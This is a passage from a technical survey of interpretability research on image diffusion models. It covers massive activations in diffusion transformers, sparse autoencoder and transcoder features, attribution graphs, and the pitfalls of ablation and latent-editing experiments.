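ConceptPrune did erase objects, including a breed of dog, by removing roughly a million weights from the feed-forward layers. The two results are compatible if drawing a dog depends on many parts of the network, so that removing a few components from the cross-attention layers doesn't stop it.

Retraining provides further evidence that related concepts share weights. Mansi and colleagues retrained selected weights to make the model forget dogs, without protecting other concepts. Its images of cats also got worse, while those of mountains and rocks were unaffected. They also found that the set of most sensitive parameters changed after every update, so a parameter's importance for a concept depends on the state of the rest of the network.

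### A few channels with enormous values

The studies above all used U-Nets. In diffusion transformers, researchers have concentrated on massive activations, values in a few channels of the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports one such channel out of 1,536 in Stable Diffusion 3, one out of 2,432 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two out of 3,072 in Flux. The same channels stand out at every image token and in every block, whereas massive activations in language models usually occur at a few special tokens, such as the first one.

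The likely cause is the way each block adds its output to the residual stream:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + αₖ ⊙ Dₖ(zₖ, t).

Here zₖ is the stream entering block k, Dₖ is what the block computes at step t, and αₖ contains one scaling factor per channel. The model calculates these factors from the step and the prompt, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own factor. In Stable Diffusion 3, channel 810 has both an unusually large factor and the massive activations.

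The scaling also makes the stream's axes special, as the style parameters do in StyleGAN2. The scaling factors change from step to step, so no fixed adjustment of the weights could undo a rotation of the stream.

The size of the massive activations depends on the sampling step and hardly on the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3, it stayed close to 150 across 1,000 prompts. It grew as the noise decreased, which led Gan and colleagues to suspect that these channels help with the fine detail that models add late in sampling.

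They tested this by setting the massive channels to zero in a single block and letting the remaining blocks run normally. Automatic scores then compared each image with the original from the unaltered model. The table shows how often the altered image won:

| Score | What it estimates | Share won by the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Match with the prompt | 0.512 |
| BLIPScore | Match with the prompt | 0.462 |
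| HPSv2.1 | Human preference | 0.028 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | Visual appeal | 0.078 |

The altered images matched the prompt about as well as the originals but almost always looked worse. The examples kept their objects, colours and layout but lost detail in hair, eyes and textures. Zeroing the same number of other channels, chosen at random, had almost no visible effect.

Gan and colleagues conclude that massive activations are crucial for local detail and have little influence on content. The evidence for an effect on detail specifically comes mainly from looking at the images, because bad colours or a distorted face would also lower HPSv2.1 and LAION-Aesthetics scores. A CLIP win rate near 0.5 means that neither image consistently fits the prompt better, but the two could still show different scenes.

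Another experiment in the paper sits awkwardly with the idea that these channels affect only detail. Gan and colleagues used the damaged model to improve the intact one, by pushing each prediction away from the damaged version:

D̂ = D + w(D − D_damaged),

where w sets the strength. If the massive channels carried only detail, the difference in brackets should contain only detail. But without classifier-free guidance, the technique also improved the match with the prompt. The BLIP score rose from 70.1 to 83.7 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 57.6 to 80.6 on Flux. Sharper images may simply be easier to recognise, or the difference may contain some content as well. With classifier-free guidance switched on, the BLIP score fell slightly.

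### One block or the whole network

Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5. For each image and layer, they ranked the channels by the absolute value of their mean across tokens, then set the top k to zero in all layers and at all steps.

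Zeroing the top-ranked channels sharply reduced both prompt match and image quality in all five models, while zeroing the same number from the bottom of the ranking had only a limited effect. Most of these models process text and image tokens in separate streams, which Turri and colleagues disrupted one at a time. Disrupting either stream reduced prompt match by a similar amount, but disrupting the image stream worsened FID and visual appeal more. Turri and colleagues describe the massive activations as the main carriers of semantic information.

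Much of the conflict probably comes from the number of layers at which the channel was zeroed. Gan and colleagues zeroed a channel in one block, so every later block could add to it again. Stable Diffusion 3 has 24 blocks, and their guidance method zeroes the channel after block 6 by default, which leaves 18 blocks that can add to it. Turri and colleagues reset the channel to zero at every layer. Repeating this over many steps is less important, at least for FLUX.1-schnell, which they ran for a single step.

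Zeroing a massive channel also rescales all the others. Each block begins by normalising its input, which includes dividing every channel by the standard deviation across channels. If a token has 1,535 channels of size 1, about half of them positive and the rest negative, and one channel of 150, the standard deviation is about 4, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary channels to about 0.25. Zeroing the massive channel lowers the standard deviation to about 1, so the ordinary channels come out of normalisation about four times as large as usual. If this happens in every layer, the picture could collapse even if the massive channel contained no information about the picture's content.

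The comparison with the weakest channels doesn't rule this out, because changing a value from 150 to 0 is a much larger intervention than changing one from 0.1 to 0. A better test would set each massive channel to its average value over many images. This would preserve the channel's usual size, and therefore the normalisation, but remove image-specific information. If the content survived, the model would mainly need the channel as a constant.

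The two groups also chose channels differently. Gan and colleagues used the same one or two channels for every image, while Turri and colleagues chose channels separately for each image and layer, and typically chose more of them. Their top 12 channels would probably include the extreme ones and others that are large but not extreme, which may depend more on the prompt. Both groups can therefore be right about the channels they tested, even though they call them by the same name.

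Differences between models are a less likely explanation. The sample images for the one-block test come from Stable Diffusion 3, which Turri and colleagues didn't test. But Gan and colleagues found massive activations with the same properties in Flux, and the collapse occurred in all five models that Turri and colleagues tested. Neither group reports zeroing the same channels in the same model, first in one block and then in all of them, a test that would distinguish between the three explanations.

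*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team as the 2025 paper, doesn't settle the matter. It was published in July, two months after Turri and colleagues' paper, and repeats the one-block test with the same win rates. The team now uses a rule to choose the channels, keeping those whose average size exceeds the median by a set ratio, and extends its guidance method to FLUX.2, SANA and PixArt-α.

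Their new version of the guidance method nevertheless moves them slightly toward the opposing view. It leaves the massive channels almost untouched in the early steps, "for global structure formation", and suppresses them in the later ones. This suggests that disrupting the channels early could change the layout, not just the detail. The evidence for this schedule is hard to assess. On Stable Diffusion 3, it achieved an HPSv2.1 score of 28.65, compared with 27.16 for constant suppression, but the 2025 paper also reported 28.65 for simple zeroing without a schedule.

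### What the strongest channels contain

Turri and colleagues also examined what the top channels contain, without switching them off. In FLUX.2-klein, they used the 12 strongest channels at the last denoising step to cluster the image tokens into two groups. They treated the group with stronger activations as the main subject and, across 1,600 prompts, compared it with a mask from a segmentation network.

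At the best layer, the strong channels had a mean IoU of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the 12 weakest channels. Random channels fell in between. The strong channels clearly reflect where the subject is, but 0.5 is a modest score because the measure averages the IoU for the subject and the background. If the subject covers 30% of the picture, a mask that labels everything as background scores 0 for the subject and 0.7 for the background, which averages to 0.35. The picture is also almost finished at the last step, so the channels could follow the subject's outline without having helped to place it.

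The July 2026 study by Gan and colleagues supports a similarly limited role for the massive channels. They found that these channels vary across the image in structured ways, though their overall size barely depends on the prompt. They then reduced the channels' dominance and used the diffusion transformers' activations as input for other vision tasks. Adding rescaled maps of the massive channels improved image segmentation only from 55.5% to 56.1% mean IoU, so most of the useful spatial information was already available from the other channels.

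Transplanting channel values between images provides stronger evidence than segmentation because it changes the image. Turri and colleagues generated a source image and a target image from the same noise with different prompts. While generating the target, they replaced the values of its strongest channels with the source's values, only within the region that the clustering had marked as the source's subject. The result often showed the source's subject in the target's scene, adapted to its lighting and perspective.

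This worked best in the middle layers and required far more than 12 channels. The best setting used 1,024 for every model except SANA1.5, which needed 512. In FLUX.1-dev, 1,024 channels are a third of the total. When Turri and colleagues replaced these channels across the whole image, without the mask and only in the middle layers, FLUX.1-dev reproduced the source image almost exactly.

To find out whether the *strongest* third is special, they repeated the masked transplant with 1,024 random channels and with the 1,024 weakest. The table shows how well the results preserved both images. The score multiplies the similarity to the source by the similarity to the target, both measured with the image-recognition network DINO, so a picture scores well only if it resembles both:

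| Model | Random channels | Weakest channels | Strongest channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 14.8 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 18.5 | 17.4 | 19.2 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 19.1 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 4.0 | 4.5 | 18.0 |
| SANA1.5 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.7 |

In Qwen-Image, the strongest channels clearly matter most, since transplanting the others hardly moved the picture towards the source. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, almost any large group of channels did equally well on this measure. In FLUX.1-dev, the strongest channels had only a small advantage. The claim that a few channels carry the content is therefore well supported for one of the five models. In the others, the content seems spread widely enough that many different sets of channels can transfer it.

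Turri and colleagues didn't investigate what individual channels encode, and their masks separate the subject from the background but don't distinguish a dog from a parachute. Nobody has yet shown that a massive channel in these models corresponds to a particular object, the way some GAN neurons correspond to trees or doors.

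## Replacing neurons with features learned by sparse autoencoders

In GANs, researchers found small groups of neurons that produce trees or doors. They have found nothing as clear in diffusion models, possibly because single neurons are the wrong units to study. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap slightly because there are too many for all of them to be perpendicular. A typical neuron then contributes to many concepts, which makes it polysemantic.

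A layer with 1,280 channels can hold at most 1,280 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular, because two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03. The overlap causes little interference if few concepts are active at once. That is plausible for images, because any one picture contains only a tiny fraction of the things a model can draw.

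A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to recover these directions from a layer's activations while the image model's weights stay frozen.

### How an SAE rewrites activations

An SAE takes the activations x at one position of the image and computes a much longer list of feature activations, z. It then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

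W_enc and W_dec are the encoder and decoder matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are constant vectors. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

averaged over many images and positions. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most feature activations to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers usually keep each column of W_dec at length 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations at each position.

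Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The first neuron has a nonzero component in all three concept directions. Suppose the SAE uses these directions as the rows of its encoder and the columns of its decoder, and both constant vectors are zero. If only the second concept is present, at strength 2, the activations are x = (−1, 1.73). The inner products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, and applying ReLU gives z = (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns 2d₂ = (−1, 1.73), which equals x. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2, all of it from the penalty.

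If the first concept is also present at strength 2, the activations become (1, 1.73) and the SAE computes z = (1, 1, 0). It finds the right two concepts but at half their strength, and the loss rises to 1.2. The method therefore depends on concepts being sparse, which is the kind of extra assumption that Locatello and colleagues proved necessary for finding meaningful axes without labels.

### A feature as a neuron and as a direction

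Write dᵢ for column i of the decoder. The reconstruction is then b_dec plus the sum of all the terms zᵢdᵢ, so each SAE feature consists of a number and a vector. Researchers can read the number at every position and draw it as a feature map, as they would for a neuron. They can also add the vector to the activations as a latent direction. To force a feature to a chosen value c, they compute

x′ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ.

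This is the earlier formula for forcing a neuron, with a learned direction in place of the neuron's axis. It also leaves the reconstruction error x − x̂ in the activations, so details the SAE didn't capture stay in the image.

In the two-neuron example, ablating the second feature changes the activations from (−1, 1.73) to (0, 0), which removes the second concept completely. Ablating the first neuron instead gives (0, 1.73), which only reduces the second concept's strength from 2 to 1.5. If concepts are in superposition, neuron ablations can fail for this reason alone.

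The autoencoder's training loss compares reconstructed activations with the original ones and doesn't involve the generated image. So a feature that is active on red dresses may not make a dress red when a researcher adds its direction to the activations.

### Naming features in a U-Net

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that generates images in one or a few steps. They took the idea from research on language models, where SAEs had split polysemantic activations into features with a single meaning. The study also tested whether features could carry an edit from one image to another, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *D-Scope*. For each edit, Surkov and colleagues generated a source and a target image, found the features whose activations differed, and transferred those features into a region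 of the source. This only works when the target image already exists, so a user who wants a new edit still has to find the right feature among thousands.

SAE features have no names, and the usual way to name one is to look at the images that activate it most. *CASL* argues that this is unreliable for pictures, because a smile also changes the cheeks, the eyes and the shape of the face. Its SAE expands the 512 channels of h-space into 65,536 features. The researchers then learn a linear map from the features to an edit,

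Δh = W_Δ z + b_Δ,

using CLIP and 1,000 photographs per concept, much as Asyrp learns its shifts. They pick the feature with the largest weights in W_Δ and use that one alone for the edit.

They scored each edit by the change in a classifier's output for the target attribute, divided by the average change for other attributes. The comparison on celebrity faces included Asyrp and BoundaryDiffusion, which finds its direction from a boundary between groups, as InterFaceGAN does:

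| Edit | BoundaryDiffusion | Asyrp | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 1.23 | 3.20 | 4.47 |
| Beard | 1.17 | 1.74 | 2.16 |
| Young | 1.41 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Blond hair | 0.88 | 1.17 | 1.39 |
| Big nose | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.06 |

CASL came first every time, but each figure is an average over only 32 images, and the scores varied widely. For "young", the standard deviation was above 1.1 for both CASL and Asyrp, while their averages differed by 0.13. CASL's clearest advantage was for smiling, where the two methods matched the text equally well but CASL preserved the person's identity much better, with a face-recognition similarity of 0.57 compared with 0.24.

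CASL's edits are limited evidence about SAE features. With one feature selected, the shift is αzᵢwᵢ. The SAE determines zᵢ, the feature's activation at each position, but wᵢ is a column of W_Δ, which comes from supervised training rather than from the SAE's decoder. Successfully adding a smile therefore doesn't show that the SAE itself found a smile direction.

A separate test measured how well the selected features identify a concept. A single feature classified images with 66% to 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so none of the 65,536 features closely matched any of these five concepts. Sixteen features together reached 99% for smiling but only 82% for a big nose.

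### Following features through the denoising steps

Editing experiments on faces had not shown when a diffusion model fixes the layout of a scene. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied how concepts develop during generation in Stable Diffusion, using object detection and segmentation to connect SAE features with objects. Their main finding, as summarised by Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) in *DifFRACT*, is that the first steps fix the composition and the middle steps fix the style.

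Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each step, so a feature at one step has no built-in counterpart at the next. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) wanted each feature to span the whole run and still show when it acts. They recorded activations at six points in a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Consecutive activations are so similar that a single SAE trained on all six together would use most of its features for content that persists from one point to the next.

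They therefore fitted a linear prediction of each activation from the previous one and kept the residual:

rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

Suppose each prediction is 0.9 times the previous value, and a channel's values at three points are 4, 5.6 and 5.04. The predictions for the second and third points are 3.6 and 5.04, so the residuals are 2 and 0. The residuals show new content only at the second point, where it entered, although the activation stays high at the third. Each SAE feature describes the first activation and all five residuals together, and it can be converted back into ordinary directions, one for each point.

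This changed what the features represented. Of the new SAE's 3,840 features, 64% had at least three fifths of their effect (measured by squared size) at a single transition, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the unprocessed activations.

To test whether the features record the timing of real changes, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger. They used 290 pairs of prompts and four possible switching times. A linear classifier then had to identify the time from the change in feature activations. Chance accuracy was 0.25:

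| SAE design | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, best five features | Share of activation variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, residuals | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Whole run, unprocessed activations | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Separate SAE per step, residuals | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| One SAE shared by all steps | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The separate SAEs have a built-in advantage in the first column because each of their features belongs to one step, so knowing which feature is active is enough to identify the step. With five features, the residual method did about as well as they did. It reconstructed the activations less accurately than the SAE trained without residuals but was better at identifying when a change occurred, so better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean more useful features.

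An early switch also changes the picture more than a late one, so a classifier could use the size of the change instead of the features involved. When Yeung and colleagues scaled all changes to the same size to remove this clue, accuracy for the residual method rose to 0.54, while the SAE trained on unprocessed activations fell to about chance. The method also worked on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer. Yeung and colleagues do not establish what the features mean or whether the features cause the changes they record.

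### Accurate dictionaries with few working features

Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, which both generate an image in one step. They used five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. Each SAE had a dictionary of 18,432 features for a layer of 1,152 channels.

Some of these SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly using only a small fraction of their features. An SAE on an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features had been active during the most recent 256,000 training samples. In a random sample of its features, only 0.5% were active in at least 64 of 1,000 images, the minimum the researchers required to judge what a feature represents.

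Massive activations could explain part of this. The measure of explained variance pools all the channels, so a channel with a much higher value than the others adds to the total variance even if it never changes. Suppose 1,151 channels vary around zero with a variance of 1 and one channel is always 150. The total variance is about 20.5, and the constant vector b_dec can account for all but 1 of it, so the SAE explains 95% of the variance with no active features. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that starting b_dec at the average activation instead of zero increased the number of features in use in every matched comparison. With this change, the TopK SAEs used a median of 98.6% of their features.

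### Steering with a single feature

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a user could type "red dress" and get a feature that makes a dress red. For each feature, they took the 64 image patches that activated it most and averaged the patches' embeddings from SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP. The search returns the feature whose average is closest to the text's embedding. A plain search for "red dress" may find a feature for dresses, so a second version subtracts the vector for "dress" first.

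They added the chosen direction only within the object's outline:

h′ = h + ρRû,

where û is the feature's direction with length 1, R is the typical size of the activations at that layer and step, and ρ is the strength. The benchmark had 1,000 cases, covering 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. The score was the increase in SigLIP 2's similarity between the edited region and the target text.

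For comparison, they built a dense reference direction for each case. They generated one image with the original prompt and another with a prompt for the desired result, using the same starting noise. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activation inside the object's outline in the first image from the corresponding average in the second. The direction uses all the channels and, unlike the feature search, draws on an image of the desired result.

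| Model | Best single feature direction | Dense reference | Share of reference gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 33.4 | 38.8 | 86% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 22.6 | 29.0 | 78% |
| SANA (multi-step) | 30.0 | 34.8 | 86% |

The gains are in thousandths of a similarity point, and "best" means the best of 15 SAEs. Averaged over all 15, the shares were 79%, 69% and 82%. Xu and colleagues also reused the features learned on SANA-Sprint in SANA, which runs for more steps, and the directions still worked. Colours and textures were fairly easy to change, while shapes and states, such as an open or closed umbrella, were harder.

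These scores are best cases because, for every image, the researchers tried ten strengths between 0.05 and 1.5 and reported the one with the highest score (best-of-sweep selection). The highest of ten noisy scores tends to be positive even if a direction does nothing useful. The researchers also used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature, choose the strength and evaluate the result, so any bias in the model could raise the final score at all three stages. They chose the dense reference's strength from the same ten, which makes the ratios fairer than the absolute gains. On SANA-Sprint, the dense reference scored higher than an image generated directly from the target prompt (38.8 compared with 37.9), probably in part because direct generation had only one attempt.

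In a second experiment with a better control, Xu and colleagues suppressed one feature for each of ten artistic styles and compared the result with suppressing the feature for a different style. Suppressing the matching feature removed the style in 53.8% of SANA-Sprint images and 44.0% of Nitro images, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% for the mismatched feature. These results are for the best SAE among those that preserved other styles and objects at least 90% of the time.

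### Are SAE features better than simpler units?

*D-Scope* and *CASL* compare SAE features with simple directions, but not on equal terms. In *D-Scope*, the dense reference beat single SAE features, but it used the target image. In *CASL*, SAE-based edits beat two kinds of h-space direction, but the edits themselves used a supervised direction.

*D-Scope* doesn't include raw neurons in its steering benchmark. They would be easy to add, because the search needs only the patches that most activate a unit, and these can be found for channels too. The researchers could then push the activations along the selected channel's axis with the same mask and strengths. Without this test, the 86% shows that a single SAE feature can be a good control, but not that training an SAE was necessary to find one. Results from language models give some reason to doubt that it was. Xu and colleagues cite the AxBench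 benchmark, on which the SAE steering methods performed worse than prompting and simple baselines.

### Tracing how features combine

An SAE describes a layer's activations at one place in the network, but not how one feature leads to another. Between two layers of a transformer lie feedforward networks, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, whose nonlinear functions make the connection hard to follow. Mazur and colleagues replaced these layers in FLUX.1-schnell with transcoders. A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input:

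MLP(x) ≈ W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec.

(Their version also adjusts x for the sampling step.) At matched sparsity, the transcoders were as accurate as comparable SAEs or slightly better.

Mazur and colleagues trained separate transcoders for the image and text streams in FLUX.1-schnell's first 16 blocks. To explain why a target feature is active in one image, they hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that image. Everything between the transcoders is then linear, so the target's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activation times a connection weight. Suppose an earlier feature has activation 3 and decoder direction (1, 2), and the target reads the stream through (0.5, −1). The weight is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and the contribution is −4.5, so the earlier feature suppresses the target. Repeating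 the calculation backwards gives an attribution graph.

In the graphs for 20 image features, the text stream's share of the total contribution fell from 89.9% at the first of FLUX.1-schnell's four steps to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" confirmed that the timing matters. It removed the cat from 72% of images when done during the first two steps, but from none of 36 images when done during the last two.

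Other graphs led to interventions that would have been hard to find from activations alone. The graph for the prompt "a baseball bat on a table" included features for words that aren't in the prompt, such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing these features left a plain wooden stick in 87.5% of images, whereas suppressing the bat features often replaced the bat with something else, such as a ball. Another graph contained a feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses cat features. Inverting this feature alone had no visible effect, and suppressing the dog features alone produced a cat in about 3% of images (1 of 36). Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36% of images, even though the dog features were suppressed less strongly.

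The best-controlled test concerned objects that the model insists on drawing red, such as a stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the image feature for red together with three text features and compared ways of choosing those three. One annotator, who didn't know which method had produced each image, judged 240 images for each row:

| How the three text features were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
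|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| None added (red feature only) | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead over the next-best method in producing the right colour wasn't statistically significant. Its main advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects, though it failed on all 30 images of a blue strawberry, apparently because removing the red also removed the strawberry.

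Mazur and colleagues repeated the timing and colour experiments on two other models, using a vision-language model to judge colour. In FLUX.1-dev, the image stream's share of the contributions rose from 22% to 94%, much as in FLUX.1-schnell. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it rose from 8.5% to only 64%. Where the unmodified model had drawn the object red, the graph's features gave the requested colour in 82% of cases on FLUX.1-dev and 66% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Features chosen because they were often active together did so in 63% and 41% of cases, respectively. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects on both models, but they still destroyed a third of them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

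These tests are limited evidence about normal generation because the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by a negative number (−80 in the colour test) rather than by zero, as in an ablation. Reversing a feature that strongly may produce effects it never has in an ordinary image. The graphs are also incomplete. For image features, the earlier features in a simplified graph account for only 46% of the target's input, and error terms account for another 30%. The examples came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

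### Finding what a model rarely draws

SAE features can also reveal things that a model is able to draw but seldom does. Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, looked for such rare attributes in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL. They generated many images for one prompt, such as a doctor, and scored each SAE feature by

s = d(1 − ν).

Here ν is the share of images in which the feature is active, and d measures how much the images that activate it differ from the average image, according to CLIP. Both run from 0 to 1. A feature with d = 0.8 that is active in 5% of images scores 0.76, while an equally distinctive feature active in 60% scores 0.32. Ranking features by frequency alone would also pick out ones that are rarely active but mean nothing.

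Sreelatha and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct the activations at several levels of detail. They kept only the coarsest level, because finer levels often split a concept into smaller parts. They call these SAE features "neurons", but they are not channels. For doctors, the method found women, framed portraits, and medical charts in the background.

Two vision-language models then checked the generated images for each attribute. On average, the attributes appeared in 19% to 22% of images, depending on the model and the set of prompts. In a study with 25 people, the attributes for chief executives appeared in 0.7 of 10 images on average, and those for sheriffs in 2.6.

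These numbers confirm that the attributes are rare, but an attribute the model never generates would look even rarer, so the images that activate each feature are better evidence that the model can generate the attribute. To make the attributes more common, Sreelatha and colleagues rewrote the prompts rather than intervening on the features. The study therefore shows that SAE features are useful for interpreting a model's activations, but not that these particular features control what it generates.

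The method also worked on FLUX.1-schnell, where the attributes found for "a photo of a doctor" appeared in 11% of images. But more of the high-scoring features were hard to interpret, and their activity was often spread across the image. The researchers suggest that a transformer's activations may be less tied to particular places in the image than those at a U-Net's bottleneck.

### Is there one correct set of features?

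In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE recovers the exact list of concepts a network uses, as one might hope if superposition is real. They studied two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further.

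"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether an SAE's set of features is complete by adding features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. The GPT-2 SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 features. Some of the added features closely resembled ones the smaller SAE already had, and these made its reconstruction worse because they represented the same information twice. Others improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller SAE had missed.

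Larger SAEs add missing concepts, but they also merge concepts, because merging lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature points halfway between them and needs an activation of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features and a large one nine, one for each combination.

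Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A feature can therefore be a mixture of concepts even when people find it easy to name.

Nobody has yet repeated these tests on the image models described here, but some results from those models suggest the same conclusion. Yeung and colleagues trained SAEs on the same Stable Diffusion activations with and without residuals, and got features with very different timing. We have no more reason to treat one set as the model's true list of concepts than the other. Xu and colleagues trained each of their 150 SAEs from only one random starting point, so their results can't show whether a second run would find the same features. They cite evidence from other research that it might not.

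Leask and colleagues still consider SAEs useful, and recommend training several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In image models, a feature that reliably turns a dress red is a useful control even if a larger SAE would divide it further, and *RAIGen* deliberately chose coarse features to suit its task. But the objection does undermine any count of the concepts in a layer, and any claim that a concept is absent because one SAE has no feature for it.

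## Testing whether an edit or an ablation explains the model

Researchers who study directions, neurons and SAE features usually change some numbers inside a model, see the image change, and conclude that the model uses those numbers to represent an object or attribute. A group of neurons seems necessary for drawing trees if switching it off removes a tree, and sufficient if switching it on adds one. Either conclusion can mislead, even when the experiment goes well.

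### Neurons that cover for one another

Suppose a generator draws a tree with strength max(r₁, r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the activations of two neurons, and both are 3. Ablating either neuron alone leaves the maximum at 3, so the tree doesn't change. Ablating both removes it. A researcher who tested one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to drawing trees.

Other ways of combining the two neurons give different results. In this table, the ablations start from (3, 3) and the insertion starts from (0, 0):

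| Strength of the tree | One neuron ablated | Both ablated | One neuron set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(r₁, r₂) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| min(r₁, r₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (r₁ + r₂)/2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

With the maximum, either neuron is sufficient for a tree, so neither is necessary. With the minimum, both are necessary, so an insertion test on single neurons would miss both neurons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "overdetermination" for cases where several pathways could each produce the same behaviour. In language models, ablating a component can fail to reveal its role because other parts of the network compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. Some backup components are inactive until the main one fails, so their activations in ordinary images would not reveal their role.

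If ablating a neuron doesn't change the output, that is therefore only weak evidence that the neuron is irrelevant. Stable Diffusion still drew dogs without its 14 "dog" neurons, but those neurons could still be part of how it normally draws dogs. Testing neurons in groups helps. The search in *GAN Dissection* can find a redundant pair because it starts with many neurons partly ablated. If both tree neurons are at half strength, the tree is weaker too, and the search can reduce both neurons further.

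Redundancy can also make a successful experiment misleading. In the case shown in the table's first row, two research groups could each insert a different neuron, see a tree appear, and conclude that they had found the tree neuron.

### What to put in place of an activation

Most ablations in GANs and diffusion models set activations to zero. Suppose a neuron always has a value between 9 and 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 from it. The neuron normally contributes between −1 and 1, but it contributes −10 when set to zero. The image may become badly distorted even though the neuron carries little information about it.

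Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average over many images, here 10. It would also be a better test for the massive channels in diffusion transformers. But the average can be unnatural too. If another neuron is at 10 for faces with glasses and at 0 for faces without, and the two are equally common, its average is 5, a value it never takes. Setting it to 5 might produce half-drawn glasses.

Resampled ablation replaces the neuron's value with its value from another image chosen at random, and repeats this with several images, so the neuron always has a value that occurs naturally. In the glasses example, about half the copied values would be 10, so a face with glasses would keep them about half the time, and the average effect would understate the neuron's importance. The copied value may also be inconsistent with the rest of the layer, for example if it comes from a face turned the other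 way.

No single kind of ablation is always right. If an object disappears under all three kinds, that is much better evidence than if it disappears only when the neurons are set to zero.

### How far an edit can go

Latent edits can also push a model into states it never reaches in normal use. In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, Jahanian and colleagues measured how far simple edits can go in BigGAN. They applied an ordinary edit to a generated image, such as zooming in or adding blue, and trained a vector w to imitate it by minimising the difference between

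G(z + αw) and edit(G(z), α).

They trained one vector for each kind of edit and used it for all the ImageNet categories.

The edits worked only over a limited range. A Persian cat grew as α increased, but only to a certain size. Zooming out eventually made the cat look unrealistic. Vertical shifts of more than about 150 pixels and zooms beyond a factor of eight also reduced image quality.

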